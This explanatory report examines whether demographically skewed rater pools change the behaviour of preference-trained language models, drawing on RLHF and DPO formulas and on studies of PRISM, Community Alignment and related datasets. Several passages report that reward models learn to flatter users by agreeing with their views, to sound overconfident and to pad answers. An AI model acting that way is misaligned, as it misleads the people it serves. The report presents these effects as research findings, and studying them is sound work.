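# Do unrepresentative rater pools change how aligned AI models behave?

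## How do raters' choices reach a model's behaviour?

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare the assistants' answers, then train the assistants to give more of the kind of answer those people preferred. The assistants are large language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next. A person who compares or scores model answers for training or evaluation is a rater (papers also say annotator or labeler), and all the raters behind one dataset of preferences make up its rater pool. A pool is unrepresentative when its composition, meaning the shares of different groups in it, differs from that of a reference population such as a country's adults or a model's users, as it usually does. Whether this mismatch changes a finished model's behaviour depends on the steps between a rater's choice and the model's output, which can preserve, amplify or remove a group's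 preferences.

### From pretraining to preference optimisation

Before raters are involved, a model is pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The pretrained model writes fluently, but it may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the standard pipeline.

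OpenAI's raters first wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. The raters then ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs. A pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the SFT model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores replaced human judgments in this step, including on prompts that no rater had seen.

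A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the raters' choices to the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *A* and *B* are two answers to it, *r* is the reward (the score), and σ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from raters' choices. If raters choose A in 73% of comparisons, the reward model fits best when it scores A one point above B. The reward depends on the prompt and the answer, with no term for the rater.

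The second formula describes where the final step leads. Training seeks high reward but charges a price for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. The price is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible solution to this trade-off:

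$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* after training, π-new, equals its probability before training, π-old, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z. The smaller β (beta) is, the more a given reward changes these probabilities. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one.

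When the two formulas are combined, Z cancels for any two answers. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so the model's new odds are its old odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer reproduces the raters' split. At lower values it exaggerates the split, and a small enough β turns a modest majority among raters into a near-certainty in the model. OpenAI used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT. A real training run may not reach the theoretical optimum, and a reward model fits its data imperfectly, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

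Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the second formula so that the model's own probabilities serve as the reward, then trains on the pairs directly. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the documentation for six model families, found DPO in later versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence of the two methods as dependent on an implicit assumption. However, both are forms of preference optimisation that start from the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a skew in the pairs can enter through either method.

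### Who the raters are

The rater pools behind well-known models could be very small. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, produced InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and roughly nine in ten held an undergraduate or master's degree. Ouyang and colleagues called the team "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

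The direction of the skew depends on where a company hires. The 21 raters surveyed for OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American. Anthropic's 2022 pool, as Chalkidis reports, was entirely US-based and 68% White. Nationality also doesn't fully show how varied a pool's judgments are. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text. It also wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A team drawn from ten countries may therefore have judged more alike than adults in those countries generally would.

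Developers have published little about who rates the models of 2025 and 2026. Chalkidis found rater demographics in early documentation but none for recent models; the papers for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how, if at all, human ratings are used in training. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. They reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, with training data among the most opaque topics, though part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies. The index covers where data workers live, what they earn and what protections they have, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing their age, education or politics.

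AI companies still use human raters. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. In the passage, Anthropic commits to fair pay and safe workplaces but doesn't state how many workers there are, where they live or what their backgrounds are. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers crowd workers in less than a page. AFP reports that the sociologist Antonio Casilli investigated data labellers in general and found that most live in low-wage countries and that they are generally between 18 and 30, though companies increasingly need specialists in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. Because his findings cover many kinds of labelling besides preference rating, they make a young and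 geographically skewed rater pool plausible for current models but don't document one.

### Two positions

The skew may do little harm, because nearly everyone wants most of what raters reward, such as accuracy, clarity and an answer to the question asked. Young graduates in Manila and retired Canadians would then train a model to behave in much the same way. Raters who had no part in InstructGPT's training did prefer its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used a larger pool of 550 raters, ten to a scenario, who chose the better course of action in everyday situations. They favoured actions showing a given trait at consistent rates across the nationalities, ages and genders recorded. These rates are averages over many scenarios, however, and two groups with the same average can still disagree about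 particular cases.

The opposing view starts from those particular cases. A contested question is one on which sizeable groups hold opposed views that facts alone do not settle. No answer to such a question pleases everyone, so raters must favour somebody. Those who hold this view point to evidence that feedback-trained models move towards particular groups' opinions on contested questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) lists the selection of evaluators among the method's open problems. Ouyang and colleagues conceded part of the case when they wrote that some rating tasks rest on value judgments, which a contractor's identity, beliefs and background may affect.

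Both views can be right about different answers. They differ on how much of a model's behaviour involves questions people disagree about, and on whether ordinary training carries differences between groups of raters through to the model's output.

### Four conditions

The composition of a rater pool affects a model's behaviour only if four conditions hold. The groups of raters must differ in their judgments, and the training prompts must elicit those differences. Aggregation, the rule (explicit or built into the training method) that turns many raters' judgments into one training signal, must preserve the differences, and the other stages of training must not override their effect. If any of these conditions fails, a developer could replace one group of raters with another and get much the same model.

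The effect of changing a rater pool depends heavily on how much its groups disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pool consists of groups A and B. A's members prefer the clearer of two answers 80% of the time, and B's members 78%. On a contested question, A's members prefer the answer that takes a particular side 70% of the time, and B's members only 30%. The developer then changes the pool from 90% A and 10% B to 50% of each.

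| Judgment | Group A | Group B | Pool of 90/10 | Pool of 50/50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the clearer answer | 80% | 78% | 79.8% | 79% | 0.8 points |
| Prefers one side of the contested question | 70% | 30% | 66% | 50% | 16 points |

The change in the pooled rate equals the change in A's share (40 points) times the gap between the groups, so it is 0.4 × 2 in the first row and 0.4 × 40 in the second. If the groups share a judgment, rebalancing even a very lopsided pool cannot change it.

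Preference optimisation then acts on these rates. If a model starts undecided in both cases and β is 0.5, the two formulas predict that it will give the clearer answer 94.0% of the time with the 90/10 pool and 93.4% with the 50/50 pool, a difference too small to notice. On the contested question, it will take A's favoured side 79% of the time with the 90/10 pool and 50% with the 50/50 pool. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the 79% to 99.9% but leaves the 50% unchanged, because an evenly split pool creates no reward gap to amplify. If B's members made up 70% of the pool, the pooled rate would fall to 42%, the reward gap would change sign, and the model would favour the other side.

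The example assumes that the groups' percentages reflect settled judgments, but they may not. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result concerns consistency and isn't direct evidence about demographic groups. But it means that changing the raters can change the data even when their values don't clash, and that an apparent gap between two groups may partly reflect differences in how carefully their members answered.

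Raters' disagreements appear in the data only if the prompts produce answers they disagree about. Of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for text generation, 11.2% for brainstorming and 4.2% for summaries. The raters also noted whether an answer expressed an opinion, made a moral judgment or denigrated a protected class, but such answers were too rare for OpenAI to find significant differences between its models. Anthropic's 2022 project, as Chalkidis describes, asked raters to provoke harmful answers and to mark the more harmful of two. Its data therefore contained many more cases on which people might disagree about harm. The difference between the same two groups of raters could be small in OpenAI's dataset and large in Anthropic's.

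In the standard pipeline, aggregation happens almost unnoticed. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money most comparisons came from a single rater, so the data could not show which prompts raters disagreed on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind this practice, that each pair of answers has one fixed preference and disagreement is noise around it. Under that assumption, the reward model blends the groups' preferences in proportion to the number of comparisons each group supplied. The effect of the pool's composition would be different under another aggregation rule. If a developer collected many votes on each pair and kept only the majority's choice, moving the example's pool from 90/10 to 60/40 would change nothing on the contested question, because the pooled rate would fall from 66% to 54%,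 still a majority.

The remaining condition concerns the other influences on a model. The second formula multiplies the starting model's probability, so a strong leaning in that model can outweigh a mild preference among raters. If the model starts with a 1% chance of taking the side that 66% of raters favour, and β is 1, training raises that chance to only about 1.9%. The demonstrations in SFT, the developer's instructions to raters and the choice of prompts also affect the model's behaviour, and much of the data that once came from human comparisons now comes from other models' judgments. If a developer writes a rule for a contested topic, that rule may determine the model's answer regardless of who the raters were.

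A change in model behaviour is material if it is large enough to reverse a stance, decide a refusal or be noticeable to users, judged against the effects of other training choices. In the example, the shift from 94.0% to 93.4% in clear answers is not material. The shift from near-certainty on one side to an even split is, unless another ordinary training choice, such as a different starting model or a new line in the raters' instructions, would have moved the answer just as far.

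## What do raters reward when they compare answers?

Researchers can use existing ratings of answers to test whether nearly everyone wants what raters reward. They look for features that go with high ratings, then measure how much the importance of those features varies between raters.

### Length, relevance and refusals

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) allows a hard test because its creators deliberately sought value-laden and controversial prompts on which people disagree. In late 2023 they recruited crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that matched the US and UK censuses. Participants talked with language models about their values, a controversial topic or any subject they chose. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

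Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. They measured twelve features of each answer and compared only answers to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result. They also controlled for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature (roughly the typical gap between an answer and the average for its prompt), holding the other features constant.

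| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

None of these features involves taking a side on a contested question. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still scored higher, but an answer's similarity to the participant's self-description made almost no difference (−0.01 points). This comparison probably overstates how much more length matters than fit with a participant's values, because word counts are exact, while software that compares two texts can easily miss whether an answer fits someone's values.

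A survey that participants took before the conversations avoids this problem. In it, they rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values or culture averaged only 54.2. Ratings of that last quality also varied nearly twice as much as ratings of helpfulness, with standard deviations of 26.3 and 14.3. People from many countries agreed that they wanted useful and accurate answers, but disagreed about whether a model should share their values.

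However, the measured features leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The model's identity and the answer's position accounted for 19.5% of the variance in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The other three quarters could reflect qualities that the features missed, such as whether an answer was correct, but also personal taste or careless scoring. Chen and colleagues' regression therefore identifies several widely shared preferences but doesn't show that they account for most of what raters reward.

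### Does it help to know the rater?

If raters' tastes differed greatly, knowing something about a rater should make their choices easier to predict. Chen and colleagues found that a single model for all participants ranked 65.8% of unseen pairs of answers correctly. Adding personal information, including people's stated priorities, their comments on other conversations and their past ratings, improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model, still shared by all participants, improved it by 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up that re-recruited 530 participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from training on an individual's preferences.

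People's tastes may still differ even though these gains are small. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical method assumes, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. The median participant held only six conversations, which was too little data to identify who those participants were. When the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the results barely correlated. Their simulations showed that real differences of the estimated size would produce a correlation about as low.

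A dataset with more ratings per person gives a better test. Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. For *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) selected 200 of them, with a median of 225 preference pairs per person. They trained a reward model with one part common to all raters and a separate adjustment for each. Removing the personal adjustments changed the model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a further test, the common part beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 2.9 points on 60 people who were not in its training data, about the same gain as for people who were.

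Eldagla and colleagues also checked that their method could detect disagreement by altering the PRISM data so that two groups of raters had opposite preferences. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 54%, near chance, to about 83% as the model learned the two groups' preferences. The method would probably have found personal differences that strong in the original data, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that its text representation did not capture. The common part also depended on the dataset. When they trained it on PRISM and tested it on Community Alignment, it did worse than the off-the-shelf model.

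### Agreement within one hired team

OpenAI had tried a smaller version of this test in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues divided the InstructGPT raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups, so they had evidently learned more than the preferences of particular raters.

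However, the held-out raters were members of the same team, and OpenAI had screened and instructed them in the same way as the rest. Testing on a fifth of the team shows whether one screened contractor can represent another, but not whether the team can represent people whom OpenAI would not have hired or who would have read the instructions differently.

Average accuracy over all comparisons can also hide sharp disagreement on a few of them. Suppose two groups agree on most prompts and hold exactly opposite preferences on the rest. A reward model that predicts 72.4% of the first group's choices would predict only 27.6% of the second group's choices on the disputed prompts. If about 6% of all prompts were disputed, overall accuracy would fall by the 2.8 points that OpenAI observed. OpenAI's prompts were mostly requests for writing, ideas and summaries, so 6% might have covered every contested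 question in the set. The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the small gains on PRISM and Community Alignment, although those datasets contain many more value-laden prompts.

### Preferences that change with the dataset

Researchers can miss a disagreement if they measure only the features they thought of in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead found features with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data into a few separable patterns. It learned how the two answers in a pair tended to differ, and a language model described each pattern in words. The researchers then estimated how much each pattern changed the chance that raters chose an answer, after allowing for length.

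They applied the method to seven public datasets, first removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness is among the qualities people are most likely to agree on, so the results cover the part of the data where disagreement is most likely. Even there, raters consistently favoured direct answers to the question, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to a dataset. The table shows changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

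| Dataset | Who judged | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Hired raters | Neutral language without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); help with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Crowdworkers in many countries | Neutral discussion of religion (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14); asserting a definite opinion (−8) |
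| LMArena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Users who upvote comments | Slang or informal language (+7) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |

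Some of these preferences conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Anthropic's raters penalised answers that went along with harmful requests, whereas LMArena's visitors usually voted for the answer that complied. The groups were in different situations, so these conflicts don't necessarily show that they hold different values. Anthropic's raters had the job of looking for harm, while LMArena's visitors judge answers to requests they typed themselves, and somebody who asks for an explicit story presumably wants one.

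The preferences raters express also depend on which answers they are shown. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values, yet recorded different kinds of preference. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they discussed abortion or religion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, so style varied little and content varied more. If both answers to a prompt are secular, a religious rater's choice between them can't show whether that rater would have preferred a religious answer.

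This may explain why Eldagla and colleagues could predict only 50.8% of choices in Community Alignment by picking the longer answer, barely better than chance. Answers from a single model may have been too similar in length for it to matter. PRISM's participants may have liked longer answers because the alternatives were so short. The median answer had 57 words, and PRISM's 2023 models worked under a length limit. Current assistants often write far more, so the size of PRISM's length effect may not carry over to them, even if raters' tastes have stayed the same.

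The sustainability result shows how easily one can mistake a preference about relevance for a political one. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found answers that brought up the environment unprompted. One user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event and received advice to rent or buy second-hand. Raters of most political views might reject that answer. But a reward model could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about the environment, and so acquire a slant its raters didn't have.

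Raters in Community Alignment all faced the same task but still had different preferences. They differed most over formatting. Most strongly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and the strength of the preference varied with age, education and gender. Reactions to cautious, traditional advice that respects authority varied by country, and reactions to spiritual reflections and to sustainability varied with politics. Movva and colleagues report that these group differences are statistically significant but do not give their size. Learning each rater's taste in paragraphs and lists from 16 conversations improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1 points, which suggests that a carefully chosen feature can reveal individual differences that a general personal profile misses.

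### What the reward model learns

A rater's preference affects training only if the reward model learns it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open-source reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the score. Before this training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore increased the reward for harmlessness, which Anthropic wanted its raters to judge, and reduced but did not eliminate the reward for eloquence.

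In 26% of the pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. Some of these human choices may have been close to arbitrary, because GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs. Where it did find a difference, its preference matched the human's in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. The raters may have made mistakes in the latter pairs, or the two models may have shared a bias from similar pretraining data. Revel and colleagues could not separate these explanations without access to that data.

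A reward model learns patterns that recur across many pairs of answers and tends to lose rare or inconsistent judgments. A small group's unusual preference may therefore disappear at this stage, while the model picks up a habit common to most raters. Revel and colleagues studied one dataset and a reward model with 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model might retain more of the rare judgments.

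### Shared preferences that make answers worse

Even if all groups of raters wanted the same things, a model trained on their ratings might not be a good one. Every group can make the same mistake, and a more representative pool would not correct it.

Length is the clearest example of what raters reward. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no connection with the density of numbers and names in the text, a crude measure of how much information it contains. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, even though PRISM's pool was much more diverse than InstructGPT's. A developer who recruited such a pool to make a model fairer would probably still train it to pad its answers.

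Confidence misleads raters in a similar way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. More recently, Movva and colleagues found that answers in the HH-RLHF dataset were 14 points less likely to win if they expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Raters may have been right to penalise many of those answers, since an assistant should help when it can. But a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalise doubt in general, and Movva and colleagues connect their finding to earlier work in which training on this dataset made models overconfident. Replacing the raters with a national sample would help only if the public were better at telling confidence from accuracy.

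Research cited by Chen and colleagues has found that raters also favour answers that agree with the user. A pool balanced between conservative and progressive raters solves this when the prompt gives no hint of the user's views, because the two groups reward opposite opinions and cancel each other out. When the prompt does reveal the user's views, the reward model can learn to agree with whoever is asking, which satisfies both groups. Balancing the pool would then remove a fixed political slant but not the tendency to flatter the user.

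LMArena's votes against refusals are a less certain case, because its visitors chose to take part and a sample of the public might vote differently. But they do show that a common preference can directly damage a model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%. They then swapped the winning and losing answers in 1,000 pairs where voters had chosen unsafe content over a refusal, and the score rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss in other abilities. The raters were the same in both cases. The model improved because the researchers overruled some of the votes, using a standard of good behaviour that they could not have derived from the votes.

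## How much of raters' disagreement do demographics explain?

Movva and colleagues found that some preferences vary with raters' age, politics and country, but did not report by how much. Most studies find that demographics such as age, ethnicity and nationality account for only a few per cent of the disagreement among raters. If they accounted for most of it, changing the mix of groups in a pool would noticeably change the data. The mix can still matter when the share is small, because a group difference too small to predict one person's rating can reverse the majority in a pool.

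### Dividing disagreement into parts

Suppose many people rate how offensive some online comments are, from 1 to 5. The ratings vary because some comments are worse than others, because some people are stricter than others, and because people slip or get bored. A mixed model is a statistical method for estimating how much each source contributes. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, applied a standard version to ratings of harmful content. In simplified notation:

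$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \mu + g_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average rating, and *v* is how far comment *j* (the item) scores above or below it. The term *g* is the adjustment for rater *i*'s demographic groups, *u* is the rest of that rater's tendency to score high or low, and ε is the remainder for that rater on that comment. Each term's variance measures its spread as the average squared distance from its mean. If the terms are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of all the ratings. The variance explained by demographics is *g*'s share of that total.

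A large item share means that raters mostly agree about which comments are worse. A large rater share means that some people consistently give higher scores than others, and the demographic share is the part of this strictness that a rater's age, gender or ethnicity predicts. The leftover part, ε, contains real disagreement as well as carelessness, though researchers often call it noise. If a devout rater minds blasphemy but tolerates swearing, and a secular rater does the opposite, their average scores may be identical, and their disagreement then appears only in ε.

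The share that demographics explain also depends on which variance it is measured against. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 100 units, of which 50 come from items, 20 from raters and 30 from the leftover part. If demographics account for one of the raters' 20 units, they explain 5% of the variance between raters but only 1% of the variance in ratings. Saakyan and colleagues report a share of the variance between raters. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to their model improved its fit in six of eight datasets and reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25%. About 95% of the variance in strictness therefore remained among people with the same recorded demographics.

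Researchers can separate these sources cleanly only if several people rate each item and each person rates several items. PRISM doesn't meet this condition, because participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else scored the answers. A low score may mean that the answer was poor or just that this participant disliked it.

### Ten sets of subjective ratings

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of raters' disagreement demographics explain in ten datasets, most of them crowdworkers' ratings of social media posts. Their "persona variables" included standard demographics and, in some datasets, raters' attitudes or habits, such as which media they used. The regression used a separate baseline for each text, so raters would not look strict just because they had rated an offensive post. The table shows seven of the ten datasets.

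| What people judged | Persona variables | The text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of posts (raters' attitudes and habits included) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability of behaviour | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Social bias in posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Offensiveness of comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
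| Social acceptability of behaviour (volunteers in 87 countries) | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

The text mattered more than the persona variables in every case. The unexplained share includes both differences in how strict individual raters are and the remaining disagreement, because Hu and Collier left out a separate term for each rater. They had found that including it barely changed the estimates for persona variables.

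For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Persona variables, again including attitudes and behaviour, explained 71.9% of the variance. Hu and Collier attribute the difference to political polarisation, which makes votes predictable, whereas judging a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

The design of the regressions probably contributes too. Every voter answered the same question, while raters judged hundreds or thousands of different texts, and the regressions gave each group a single adjustment for all of them. Suppose Democrats find attacks on Democrats toxic, Republicans find attacks on Republicans toxic, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both. The two groups' average scores would be the same, so the regressions would put the demographic share at zero even though the groups disagreed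 about every post.

Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it is linear and ignores combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and conservative. Their percentages are therefore better evidence of differences in strictness between groups than of how often groups disagree over particular texts.

### Predicting one person's ratings

A neural network can learn patterns that a simple regression misses, including different reactions to different texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings. They gave it the kind of output layer that reward models use. The data were 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of texts, or the safety of chatbot conversations.

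The researchers compared four kinds of input to a model: the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with an ID number for the rater, and the text with both the demographics and the ID number. On new texts rated by people whose ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions. The ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference.

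This comparison alone is weak evidence about whether demographics matter, because a model with enough of a person's ratings can learn the effect of their age and gender from their ID. The test on people who were not in the training data is more informative. IDs could not help there, but demographics could have. They improved predictions only negligibly over the text alone, so the model had learned almost nothing about how older women, for example, generally rate texts.

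Orlikowski and colleagues then found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater's combination of characteristics was unique. For example, a description of the only Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree identified him just as an ID number would. There was no consistent improvement for raters with common profiles.

The success of the ID numbers also shows that much of the disagreement a regression leaves unexplained comes from stable, personal differences that four demographic facts don't capture, rather than from carelessness. If individual differences were random, past ratings could not help predict future ones. The ID numbers also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, most clearly on texts that divided the raters.

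The model could still have missed small effects of group membership. For the test on new raters, it learned from only 86 people in the safety task and fewer than 200 in two others, so many demographic combinations had one member or none. All the raters were from the United States, and the data had no information on their politics or religion. A 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein also found conflicting results, with demographics improving predictions and ID numbers making them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues cite this study and suggest that the choice of dataset and model architecture might explain the conflict. Earlier work that they review found the strongest demographic effects when a text concerns the rater's own group, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments.

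### Strictness disappears when people compare answers

Most of these datasets contain scores for single texts, but preference training usually relies on comparisons between two answers, where a rater's general strictness has no effect. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) shows this with PRISM's 100-point scale. It estimates an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 participants. The offset captures how high the person scores in general, and the slope captures how much their score rises as a reward model's score rises.

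Adjusting for both numbers reduced the typical error in predicting a participant's score from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a participant would choose stayed at 68.3%, because the offset raises or lowers both answers' scores equally, and stretching or compressing a person's scale cannot change which answer scores higher.

Raj also tested whether six personal characteristics, including age, region and education, predicted these numbers. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. That share is also very small, but it concerns strictness, which preference pairs discard. Preference pairs record which of two answers a person likes better, and a simple mixed model of single ratings leaves disagreement about that in its unexplained variance.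 A low demographic share in such a model therefore doesn't limit how much groups can differ in their comparisons. Strictness still matters when raters label answers one at a time as safe or unsafe, because a stricter group will call more of them unsafe.

### Do groups prefer different models?

Two large datasets allow a more direct test, because participants in both chose between answers from different language models. In PRISM, participants also chose what to talk about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* sorts their opening prompts into 22 topics and uses regressions to estimate how gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion changed the chance that someone would raise each topic. The regressions control for whether the participant had opted for a conversation about values, about a controversy or about anything at all.

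Eleven per cent of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But the groups' interests overlapped heavily. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

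These differences can affect training if raters also write the prompts. A pool with few Americans would supply fewer questions about abortion, so a reward model trained on its choices would have less evidence about how people want those questions answered.

PRISM compared how different groups' preferences ranked the 21 models, using participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, the 7-billion-parameter Llama fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. The paper's regression on the scores tested the effects of formatting, length and refusals rather than demographics.

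In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited a much larger sample, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, to compare 28 models for their evaluation project, HUMAINE. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or declared a tie, both for the conversation overall and for four specific qualities. The analysis used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties and gives each demographic group its own adjustment for each model. It could therefore detect a group that liked one model more and another less, which a single adjustment per group would miss.

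On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

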